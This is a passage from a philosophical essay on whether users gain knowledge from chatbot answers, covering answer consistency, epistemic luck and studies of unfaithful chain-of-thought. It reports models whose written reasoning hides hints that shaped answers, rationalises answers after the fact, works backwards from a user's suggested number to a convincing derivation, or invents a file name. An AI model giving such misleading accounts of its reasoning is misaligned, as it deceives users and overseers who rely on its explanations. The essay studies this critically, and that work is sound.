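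The consistency score was the probability that two replies picked at random would give the same date. If 24 of the 32 replies gave one date and eight gave another, the score would be 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, or 62.5%. GPT-4 had the highest average, 70.5%. Models were more consistent about famous people, whose birth dates presumably appear more often in the training text.

GPT-4 was right 54.4% of the time overall, and 90.8% of the time when all 32 replies agreed. Falcon-7B, a much smaller model, gave 32 matching replies for 20 people, but the date was right for only one of them. FLAN-T5, another small model, gave fully consistent replies for four people and was wrong about all four.

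These models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures don't show how well a current chatbot does with birthdays. They do show that a user can't interpret agreement without knowing something else about the model, because perfect agreement was good evidence of a correct date from GPT-4 and almost none from Falcon-7B.

### Whether perfect agreement rules out luck

Jacomy and Borra propose a way for a model to have knowledge. They count whatever a model asserts as its "belief" and the consistency of its replies as a justification. They hold that perfect consistency is enough to "reasonably rule out epistemic luck". GPT-4 correctly gave Steve Jobs's birth date as 24 February 1955 for all 32 wordings of the prompt, so they conclude that it knew the date. They acknowledge that a better procedure might count fewer answers as knowledge.

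They are probably right that GPT-4's answer about Jobs wasn't lucky, because his birth date is so widely published. But the consistency of its answers doesn't establish this. A chatbot that answers "1 January" whenever it has no record of a birth date would also give 32 identical replies about a person born on that day, and if consistency were enough, it would count as knowing the date.

Falcon-7B would likewise count as knowing the one date it got right. It may have retained that date. Even someone who knew the five-year period in which a person was born would guess the full date correctly about once in 1,826 attempts, so 20 such guesses would have about a 1% chance of including a correct one. But the consistency of the model's replies is no reason to think it retained this date, since its 19 wrong dates were just as consistent.

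Jacomy and Borra could reply that they apply the test only to *true* answers, where luck may be rare. Suppose a model has retained 600 of 1,000 people's birthdays and always gives 1 January for the other 400. About one of those 400 was born on 1 January. The model gives about 601 correct answers, all consistent, and only about one of them is lucky.

However, a model that guessed a new date each time would also get about one of the 400 right on its first reply, so a correct answer is just as unlikely to be lucky without a consistency test. Luck is rare here because there are so many possible dates. If each question had four possible answers, each correct equally often, a model that always chose the same one when it had no record would get about 100 of the 400 right. One in seven of its correct answers would then be lucky, and none of those lucky answers would change if the user asked again.

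### Errors that survive resampling

Consistent errors are not confined to models from 2023. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five fairly small open models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. This training multiplied by 10 to 35 the number of wrong answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. When the researchers sampled ten more answers to each of these questions, the trained models kept producing the same false name in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy distinguished correct from incorrect answers 78% of the time before this training and 51% afterwards, hardly better than chance.

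Training can make a model's answer stable under resampling without supplying the fact the model lacks, which is a difficulty for anyone who identifies safety with that stability. When a model lacks a fact, its probabilities may be spread over many candidate answers, and training can concentrate them on one. If that answer happens to be right, a user's belief based on it would count as unsafe before the training and safe afterwards, although neither version of the model had a record of the fact. Explanationism, on which people know something only if they believe it because it is true, implies that the user lacks knowledge in both cases.

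The size of the effect is uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues also tested models with this kind of training, and their method still reached 79%. They used different questions and a higher temperature, which would make guesses vary more. Other recent results fall in between. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy reached about 60% on a newer set of questions. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that a small Llama 3 model gave ten identical replies for about 12% of its errors. That is far below 68.4%, but Huang and colleagues counted only errors that already had a very high probability.

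Larger models also repeat their mistakes. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers from GPT-4.1 to difficult multiple-choice science questions. At least 80% of the answers agreed in 77% of the sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. A smaller check of Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 questions found an error rate of 36% at the same level of agreement. Some questions may have had faulty answer keys, and newer models have since replaced both GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7. But *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) reports that a model called Astra gave the same label every time to 28 of 30 legal items, and six of those labels were wrong.

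An answer that looks safe when the same prompt is resampled may look unsafe when the wording varies too. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of questions. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, three language models were less consistent across varied requests than across the same number of identical ones, by up to 20 percentage points, though the test had only 30 items, so the true difference could be much smaller.

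Rewording a question doesn't expose every error either. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found that when language models gave the same answer for every order of the options, they were still wrong 17.8% to 21.5% of the time.

A second model's answer isn't independent evidence either, because models that learn from similar text can acquire the same mistakes. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of the questions that Ding compared, and they chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice as many as chance would predict. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes problems on which four models all gave the same answer and it was marked wrong. Such errors need to be counted with care, because in one case the models had given the correct quantity per mole when the marking scheme required it per gram.

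Whether a model's answers agree can also depend on when it is asked. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) studied a small model that works through mathematics problems before answering. The researchers interrupted it partway and asked for its answer using two different wordings. The two answers matched less than half the time early in its reasoning, but 87% of the time near the end. In an earlier check of 134 cases where interim answers agreed but were wrong, the model had settled on the wrong answer in only a quarter. In more than half, it had not yet reached an answer and gave a placeholder.

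These studies all count errors, but a model that keeps repeating a false invention will presumably also keep repeating one that happens to be true. Identical replies can reasonably make a user more confident, so asking such a model again may only strengthen the Gettier case.

### Records that a model recalls only sometimes

The opposite mistake is to treat every unstable answer as a guess. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they gave a model the text that came before a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, one might ask where Oasis played its first gig, and another which famous band played its first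 gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored between 95% and 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall between 25% and 33% of them when the researchers turned off the step-by-step "thinking" that the models can do before answering. Across the models tested, thinking recovered between 40% and 65% of the stored facts that a model couldn't recall directly. This shows that an answer can be unstable even when the model has stored the fact. Failed recall may also explain some of the correct answers that models lost in Kalai and colleagues' experiment when they withheld inconsistent answers.

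Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a user that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, because the model has retained this fact, but names another band when the user asks the question in reverse. If the reversed question counts as close, the user's belief about Oasis may be unsafe. But the wrong answer to the reversed question seems a poor reason to deny that the user learned where Oasis first played, since a person can know who wrote a novel without being able to name the novel when given only the author.

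Calderon and colleagues say that a model knows a fact if more than half of its gradable replies to each of the four questions are correct. They usually collected eight replies to each question, so five correct ones would be enough. Suppose a model has retained the date of the footbridge but recalls it in only five samples out of eight, and invents a year in the other three. A user who asks once and gets the retained date could easily have got a false one, so the belief is unsafe. Explanationism gives a different result, because the true date explains the reply that the user received. Aptness probably gives the same result as explanationism, since even an archer who misses three shots in eight can hit the target through skill. The theories disagree more clearly here than in any of the three original cases, because the answer has a good source that often fails.

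Defenders of safety can reasonably reply that most people wouldn't claim to learn dates from a friend who invents them three times in eight and gives no sign of it. But the friend may still know the date when the memory returns. The example therefore supports safety more strongly as a condition on the *user's* knowledge than as a test of whether the model's answer was an accident.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, separated missing knowledge from failed recall by looking for any change of wording, instruction or temperature that would turn a small model's wrong answer into a right one. They called the original error a "semantic illusion" if they found such a change and a "confabulation" if they didn't. They therefore use "confabulation" for stable errors, whereas Farquhar and colleagues use it for unstable ones. With ten rewordings, 62% of the wrong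 answers were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. The model had expressed uncertainty in the remaining 2%.

A single correct answer doesn't show that the model had stored the fact. Suppose the model hasn't stored it and chooses at random among 20 plausible names, one of which is right. Over 30 rewordings, it has about a 79% chance of naming the right one at least once (1 − 0.95³⁰). A lucky guess would then count as recovered knowledge under this procedure. Kim and colleagues also exclude questions that the model answers correctly the first time, so they don't test lucky first answers.

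Adding an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" cut the share of confabulations from 36% to 4% and raised the share of answers with expressed uncertainty to 32%. So in many cases where the answer had stayed the same under every other change, the model now admitted it didn't know. This is useful evidence that a stable answer had no good source, but it doesn't count against safety, because a user who reads "I don't know" forms no false belief.

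### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of how it reached an answer. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, did this with GPT-2 XL and two versions of Llama 2, all now very old. If a model completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have retained the writer's birthplace, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name, as with the painter Virtanen.

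Researchers collected examples of guesswork, heuristics (rules of thumb) and recall. An answer counted as guesswork if it was not among the model's three most probable answers for at least five rewordings of the question. For heuristics, they used stable answers about people whose names a program had generated. The model couldn't have retained any facts about these people, so it must have relied on a cue such as the form of the name. For recall, they used stable, correct answers about well-known subjects where they could find no such cue.

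By this definition, heuristic answers stay the same when the question is reworded, so rewording alone can't distinguish them from recalled facts. The generated names come closer to testing the third kind of variation, because an imaginary person has no true birthplace for the model's answer to depend on.

The researchers then used a method called causal tracing. They corrupted the model's internal representation of the name, which made its original answer less probable, then restored one part of the computation at a time and measured how much of the lost probability came back. For recalled facts, the most important part was in the middle layers of the network, at the end of the name. For guesses, it was in the late layers, at the end of the prompt. For heuristics, no single place was decisive. A small classifier trained on these measurements sorted examples into these three categories and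 a fourth, ordinary text that didn't state a fact. It was right between 72% and 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 correct answers from GPT-2 XL that earlier researchers had treated as recalled facts. They judged that 510 of these probably relied on heuristics, and that 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised them. Many correct answers, at least from this old model, may therefore not have come from stored facts. The method is far from exact, because it uses Wikipedia page views to estimate what a model has memorised, and its filters miss some cues. The internal differences may also partly reflect how probable an answer was rather than where it came from.

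Evidence of this kind most directly helps someone who thinks that knowledge depends on why an answer is true. If the method worked on current models, it might show that a default "1 January" did not come from a record, even though the reply never changed. Explanationists could then say that the person's birthday played no part in producing the answer, and defenders of aptness could say that the model had used no ability to recall dates.

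Defenders of safety could use the same evidence to decide which other answers count as close possibilities. If the model recalled a record of this person's birthday, the close possibilities are those in which it recalls that record again. If it produced a default answer, they include cases where it gives the same answer about other people, and nearly all of those answers are false. This gives the right result for the lucky birthday, but defenders must first find out how the model produced the answer.

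## Whether the written reasoning is what the answer rests on

A right triangle with shorter sides of 5 cm and 12 cm has a third side of 13 cm, so its perimeter is 30 cm. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the perimeter, and it answers "30" and explains that you find it by multiplying 5 by 12 and halving the result. That method gives the area, and it produces the right number here only because this triangle's perimeter in centimetres happens to equal its area in square centimetres. The only other right triangle with whole-number sides for which the two numbers are equal has sides of 6, 8 and 10.

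The model may have remembered the answer and added the bad explanation afterwards, as with cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

| Written reasoning | The answer rests on it | The answer rests on something else |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The model works out the third side, 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 | The model remembers 30 and adds the same correct working |
| Unsound | The model uses the area formula and gets 30 by coincidence | The model writes that the third side is 16, but then adds 13 and gets 30 |

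The example of the slip from 16 to 13 comes from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on whether models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. Researchers call the reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't.

The model that used the area formula was right by accident. In the right-hand column, whether the model was right by accident depends on what its answer actually rested on, which could be a reliable memory or a guess. Even perfect working doesn't rule out a guess, because a model could guess 30 and then write a correct derivation of 30. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) makes this point about consistent reasoning in general. Reading the steps can't show whether they led to the answer or only explain it afterwards.

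### Having a reason and using it

The columns of the table depend on what philosophers call the basing relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* gives the example of two students, Anna and Barry, whose exceptional papers and exams are strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get an A because of this evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes it is true. Barry has a good reason for his belief but doesn't hold it for that reason.

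Most theories of basing are causal. They hold that a belief rests on a reason if the reason produces the belief, or keeps it in place, in an appropriate way. The qualification "in an appropriate way" is meant to exclude cases like one from Alvin Plantinga, in which someone suddenly sees Sylvia, is so rattled that they spill hot tea on their leg, and comes to believe that their leg hurts. Their belief that they see Sylvia helped cause the belief about their leg, but it isn't a reason for it.

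Keith Lehrer argued that a reason need not cause the belief it supports. In his example, a lawyer's client has almost certainly committed seven murders, and everyone thinks he committed an eighth. The lawyer is superstitious and believes the client is innocent of the eighth because of a card reading. He then finds a complicated argument that shows the client is innocent of that murder, and he recognizes that it does. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone could not convince him, and he still believes the client is innocent only because of his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief comes solely from the cards, the lawyer doesn't know that his client is innocent and isn't justified in believing it.

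Lehrer's verdict fits doxastic theories, which hold that a belief rests on a reason if the person takes the reason to be a good one. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also describes a dispositional theory, which holds that a belief rests on a reason if the person would tend to revise or give up the belief if they lost the reason. The lawyer's belief fails this test because he would keep it without the argument as long as he trusted the cards.

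A doxastic theory, on which an answer rests on whatever reasons the model would endorse, is of little use for finding out whether a model was right by accident. Under such a theory, a model that cited the area formula and defended it when asked would count as having used it, even if it had remembered the answer. Whether the model was right by accident depends on why the answer is right, which is a causal question. Kevin McCain's causal theory identifies the causes of a belief roughly by what would change if one intervened on them. Researchers who study models' reasoning use much the same test, but they can carry out the intervention.

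### How a model added 36 and 59

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and another part worked out the last digit. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

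The explanation was sound, but it described a different method from the one the model had used. A model learns to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, and nothing in that training makes the explanation match the model's own way of adding. Still, 95 was not a lucky answer, because the internal method was a real way of adding the two numbers. The model would presumably have got 96 if the second number had been 60.

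In this experiment, the explanation came after the answer, so it can't have produced it. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer can then rest on the reasoning, but it may not. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can fail. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps rationalise an answer the model had already chosen. In a spurious chain, the steps look coherent but have no causal connection to the question or the answer.

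### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

One way to test for unfaithful reasoning is to give a model a clue that changes its answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Miles Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 by arranging multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

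Those models are long obsolete, and they were not trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that were trained to do so. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign of honesty.

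Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six types of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These rates are only loosely comparable with the earlier figures, because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Barez and colleagues also cite other researchers' warning that tests with hints can overstate unfaithfulness.

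A user may see less than these figures suggest, because the answer alone usually doesn't mention the hint. By a simple keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of cases in their preliminary reasoning, but in only about 28.6% in their answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence and then suppress it, though part of the gap could arise because answers are shorter and leave out most of the reasoning.

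The hints most relevant to lucky answers are those that lead to the truth. Young reports that Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If that pattern holds more widely, a correct answer that came from a hint will very often come with an explanation that doesn't mention the hint.

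Whether such an answer is lucky depends on the hint. If the hint came from an answer key, the model's answer was right because the key was right. But the hint can also be a user's guess. In an experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4. Its internal steps showed that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

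Suppose a user guesses the answer to a problem like this, happens to be right, and asks the chatbot to check it. The chatbot produces a derivation that ends in the user's number. The guess now has what looks like independent support, so a belief that had no justification has become a Gettier case. If the user had guessed 3, the chatbot might have produced an equally convincing derivation of 3.

### Asking the question in reverse

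Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", where exactly one answer should be yes.

In one pair of questions, researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare the Ajay River in India with the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, the model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. It gave the same answer in 198 of 200 attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

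A user who asked only the first question would have received a true answer with a good argument. But the model didn't apply that argument consistently, so its answer may have come partly from a tendency to say no to questions in this form. This may be a case where the written reasoning was sound but the answer did not rest on it, or rested on it only in part.

Each model answered every question in the 4,834 pairs ten times. The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model was biased towards yes or no on that type of question, and the correct answer to the question it got wrong more often went against that bias. By this measure, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

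Another explanation, which Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge, is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts determine the answer. In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model cited different facts for the two questions, such as two release dates for the same film, but argued in the same way. These could be failures of memory, though the researchers think the changes are too convenient for that. In about 18% of the pairs, the model relied on the same facts but argued differently, which poor recall can't explain.

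### Changing a step in the working

A more direct test is to alter the reasoning itself. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* gives precise definitions for a simple problem in which a question q determines an intermediate step s, and the step determines the answer a:

s = f(q) and a = g(s).

One can test whether the model's answer depends on the written step or directly on the question by pairing the question with a step s′ that doesn't belong to it. A model that reasons from the written step will output g(s′), while one that skips it will output g(f(q)), the correct answer. If one inserts the claim that the triangle's third side is 16 cm, a model that relies on its working will answer 33, and one that doesn't will still answer 30.

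In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether the answers of Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model from 2024, depend on its written reasoning. They took correct answers that the model had reached in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue from there. On school-level mathematics problems, the model then gave a wrong answer only 3.9% of the time, and 94.5% of the time it reached the correct answer without remarking on the error. It gave a wrong answer 22.3% of the time on general knowledge questions and 40.9% of the time on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

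The researchers had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and words in the others, so the difference might have come from the type of change. To check, they also made verbal changes to the easy mathematics and numerical changes to hard arithmetic. The verbal changes led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, and the numerical changes in 64.5%. The difficulty of the task for the model mattered far more than the type of change.

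The working on easy problems may still have contributed to the answers. A model might use a written step when the step looks right and recalculate when it looks wrong. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model finding the square root of 144. If a researcher deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the working, the model still answers 12, perhaps because it has also memorized the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a belief with two sufficient reasons to a table with four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle that could hold it up alone. If the table stays up after one support is removed, that support may still have been bearing weight.

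The hard tasks provide clearer evidence, because a model that goes wrong after a step is altered has probably used that step. This suggests that real derivation cases are most likely to occur on hard problems. A model usually has some other way of reaching the answer to an easy problem, so a bad line in its working may not matter. It depends more on what it has written when the problem is hard, so an error that leads to the right answer is more likely to do so by luck. Such cases should still be rare, since most errors on hard problems lead to wrong answers.

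*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) partly supports this. It found that models gave the same answer with and without written reasoning mostly when they already strongly favoured one answer. However, unfaithful reasoning was more common when their preference was weak, so an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning is a different problem from an explanation that misrepresents the answer.

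### Predicting what a different question would change

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edit the question rather than the reasoning. They judge an explanation by whether it helps someone predict how the model's behaviour will change. In one example, they asked Gemma-3-27B about a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, the model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

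The model had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. If the function had done what its names suggest, the same shortcut would have given the right range, and a line-by-line explanation would have hidden the shortcut from the user. Since programmers usually choose names that fit, that answer wouldn't be pure luck. It would resemble inferring the painter Virtanen's nationality from her surname.

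In another of their examples, a model had to use a software tool on a missing file and confabulated a file name. It did this because it had been instructed to respond with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it reported that the file was missing. If a file with the invented name had happened to exist, the model's request would have looked informed.

Tools for reading a model's internal states may not reveal what an answer rests on. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them by giving them to another AI system, which had to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their output often included both the relevant feature of the question and the resulting behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. As with 16/64, a user will probably learn more by asking a similar question, such as one about a triangle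 with sides of 3, 4 and 5, which has an area of 6 but a perimeter of 12.

### Correct mathematics with missing steps

Studies that grade the reasoning separately from the answer can show how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues found many such cases, mainly in a small model. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for them in larger models, using 215 problems from the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics exam for undergraduates. They excluded problems whose answers were easy to guess and kept only correct answers.

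One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c that satisfy

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, showed that n = 1 works. It then tried a single combination for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n of 2 or more. The answer, that only n = 1 works, is correct, but one failed attempt is almost no evidence about the infinitely many other combinations. The same model judged the deduction invalid when shown this step in a new conversation.

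The problem comes from the 2024 exam, which appeared after the models' training data ended, so Claude can't have remembered the published answer. This makes it a better candidate for a derivation case than most. Even so, the answer may not have rested only on the failed attempt. Many competition problems of this form have a small value of n as their only solution, and a model that has learned this pattern could make a good guess and present it to the user as a proof.

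Such steps tended to recur on the same problems. When Arcuschin and colleagues had models answer the affected problems again, 65% of the new solutions also contained an illogical shortcut, compared with 18.8% of solutions overall. For all three developers tested, models that reasoned at length took fewer shortcuts than those that didn't. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are far better at mathematics.

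*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) reports a lower figure. Of 2,100 solutions to mathematics problems, 996 had the correct answer, and 66 of these (6.63%) scored 3 or less for reasoning quality alone. The paper suggests that these were "lucky guesses", but some may not have been. The human graders who checked the automatic scores gave marks for matching a set of standard steps, so an unusual or very brief solution could score badly without being wrong.

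### Changes that worked for another reason

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) applies the philosophy of luck to a model's explanations. The main experiments used Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In each round, the model looked at some measurements, stated what it thought was limiting performance, chose a change, and saw the result. It had two tasks: to make small programs run faster by changing instructions to the compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, and to improve the training of a small neural network that classifies images.

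Chacón Sartori counted an action as successful if the change improved the result, and an explanation as successful if the measurement it named changed as the model had predicted.

| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Neural network tuning | 60% | 90% |

If both percentages cover the same rounds, they limit how often the model could have chosen well but explained badly. In compiler tuning, this happened in at least 31% of rounds (72 − 41) and at most 59%, since only 59% of the explanations failed. In neural network tuning, it happened in at most 10%, and the typical failure was a good explanation with a bad choice. In one round, the model correctly diagnosed why training had become unstable, but its remedy raised the network's error on unseen images from 0.77 to 1.17.

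Chacón Sartori reads the compiler results as epistemic luck. In the main example, the model recommended processing several numbers at once, on the grounds that the program would then wait less often for data missing from its fast memory. The program did get faster, but the rate of missing data stayed at about 22.2%. On this reading, the success was accurate but not apt, in Sosa's sense, because it didn't come from the competence the explanation seemed to display. Chacón Sartori concludes that the model's actions lack the proper basing relation to its explanations that real understanding would require.

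A false explanation doesn't make a successful action lucky. Many cooks sear meat "to seal in the juices". Searing doesn't do that, but it does improve the flavour by browning the surface. A cook who has always had good results can know that searing makes the meat taste better while being wrong about why. Chacón Sartori's own account of the compiler results is similar. People have written about compilers for decades, so the model's training text contained good rules of thumb, which led to good choices even when the model couldn't identify the mechanism. If that is right, the choices came from competence rather than luck, though not from the competence the explanations described.

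The data are also too limited to support a firm conclusion either way. They cover only two tasks, which differ in many respects besides how much the model could observe. The measure of explanations is a proxy that can change for unrelated reasons or fail to reflect a correct mechanism. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. In the main example, the best speed-up was only 1.0127 times, a little over 1%, so the success to be explained is very small.

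The 72% success rate is also in doubt. In a separate test on the same kind of programs, Chacón Sartori varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. On average, its actions succeeded 33.3% of the time with five rounds of history and 20.0% with ten. The paper doesn't reconcile these rates with the main result. If the lower rates are closer to the truth, the model's actions in compiler tuning succeeded less often than its explanations did, and there are far fewer successes to attribute to luck or skill.

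### When only the user is lucky

There is good reason not to treat unfaithful reasoning as a sign that a correct answer was lucky. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistently clear association between how unfaithful a model's reasoning was and whether its answer was correct. It also found that answers that depended on the wrong parts of the reasoning tended to be more uncertain, so unfaithfulness may sometimes accompany guessing. But a process can be reliable even when the account of it is false, as in the addition example.

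An experienced doctor may recognise a disease at a glance and then justify the diagnosis with signs from a textbook. Barez and colleagues describe a model that similarly copies a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and then explains it with textbook medicine. If similar cases are a good guide to the disease, the diagnosis is not correct by accident. A doctor who accepts it because the model has an excellent record may know what is wrong with the patient.

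A doctor who relies on the explanation can be in a worse position. Suppose the explanation cites a high reading in the patient's blood test, but the laboratory mixed up two samples without anyone noticing, and the reading belongs to someone else. The patient does have the disease, and the model would have given the same diagnosis whatever the reading was. If the doctor believes the diagnosis only because of the blood test, the belief is justified but true by luck, so the doctor is in a Gettier case even though the model's answer was well founded.

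If the explanation had been faithful, the model's diagnosis would also have rested on the mixed-up sample, and both the doctor and the model would have been right by luck. A faithful explanation can therefore still give a bad reason, but it lets the user see which facts the answer depends on, and so what to check. When the laboratory discovers its mistake, a doctor who trusted the unfaithful explanation will probably drop a diagnosis that the model had good grounds for.

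Researchers, at least, often seem to rely on written reasoning as a guide to what a model did. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, the method or a claim about safety depended on the written reasoning being faithful. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medicine. Barez and colleagues reject the reply that people's explanations are no better, partly because in critical work what people say can be checked against documents and other evidence.

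Sometimes only the model is lucky. Suppose it guesses that the triangle's perimeter is 30 and then writes out the correct working. A user who follows each step and sees that it is right knows the perimeter, however the model reached its answer. Arcuschin and colleagues advise using written reasoning to discount unreliable answers rather than to certify correct ones, because the reasoning may leave out much of what produced the answers. That advice is sensible for judging how the model reached its answer, but a valid proof establishes its conclusion even if its author guessed the conclusion first.

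The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer imagined a "debasing demon" that leaves people with true beliefs and adequate reasons for them, but makes the beliefs rest on something else. A model would be in a similar condition if its explanations were always sound but it never used them to reach its answers. Its users could still learn a great deal by checking the explanations, though they could fully check only those that contain everything they need, as the one about the triangle does. The argument about the Ajay River also depends on the river being in India, which a user who has never heard of the river has to accept from the model.

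## Whether a source's inventions spoil its well-founded answers

A chatbot may correctly recall one paper and invent the next one on its list. A user who believes the first citation got it from a good source, because the chatbot produced it as a result of the paper's existence. But the same user would have believed the invented citation just as readily. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether nearby fakes can prevent a belief like this from being knowledge, mostly using the example of someone who sees a real barn in an area full of fake ones.

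### Henry and the papier-mâché barns

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, describes Henry, who is driving through the countryside and naming things for his son, including a barn. The barn is real and in full view, and Henry has excellent eyesight, so most people would say he knows that it is a barn. Goldman then adds that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts, which look exactly like barns from the road. Henry hasn't come across any of them yet, but he would have mistaken any of them for a barn. Goldman thought that anyone who learned this would be strongly inclined to withdraw the claim that Henry knows.

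The example counted against Goldman's own causal theory, so he replaced that theory with the condition that a person knows something only if they can distinguish the actual situation from any relevant alternative in which it is false. It is always possible that Henry is looking at a mere front, since someone could have put one up anywhere, but the fakes make that possibility relevant.

Goldman left open what makes an alternative relevant. He asked whether it would matter if the only fakes were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He was attracted to the view that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle such questions. On that view, people tend to count an alternative as relevant if it is likely, or if someone has just brought it up.

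### A recalled citation among invented ones

Suppose a user asks for a study of lighting on footbridges. The model has retained one and outputs "Hale (1987), Lighting on Footbridges". If the user had asked about handrails instead, the model would have invented a citation that matches no real study.

Hale's paper influenced the output, unlike Marsh's paper in the reference case. If there is any luck here, it is that the user asked about lighting and not handrails.

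The comparison with Henry is imperfect. If the building in front of him had been a fake, he would still have believed it was a barn. If Hale had never written the paper, the model would probably have invented a citation, but almost certainly not this one. The user would then not have believed that Hale published *Lighting on Footbridges* in 1987. On Goldman's test, the user therefore seems to know that Hale did.

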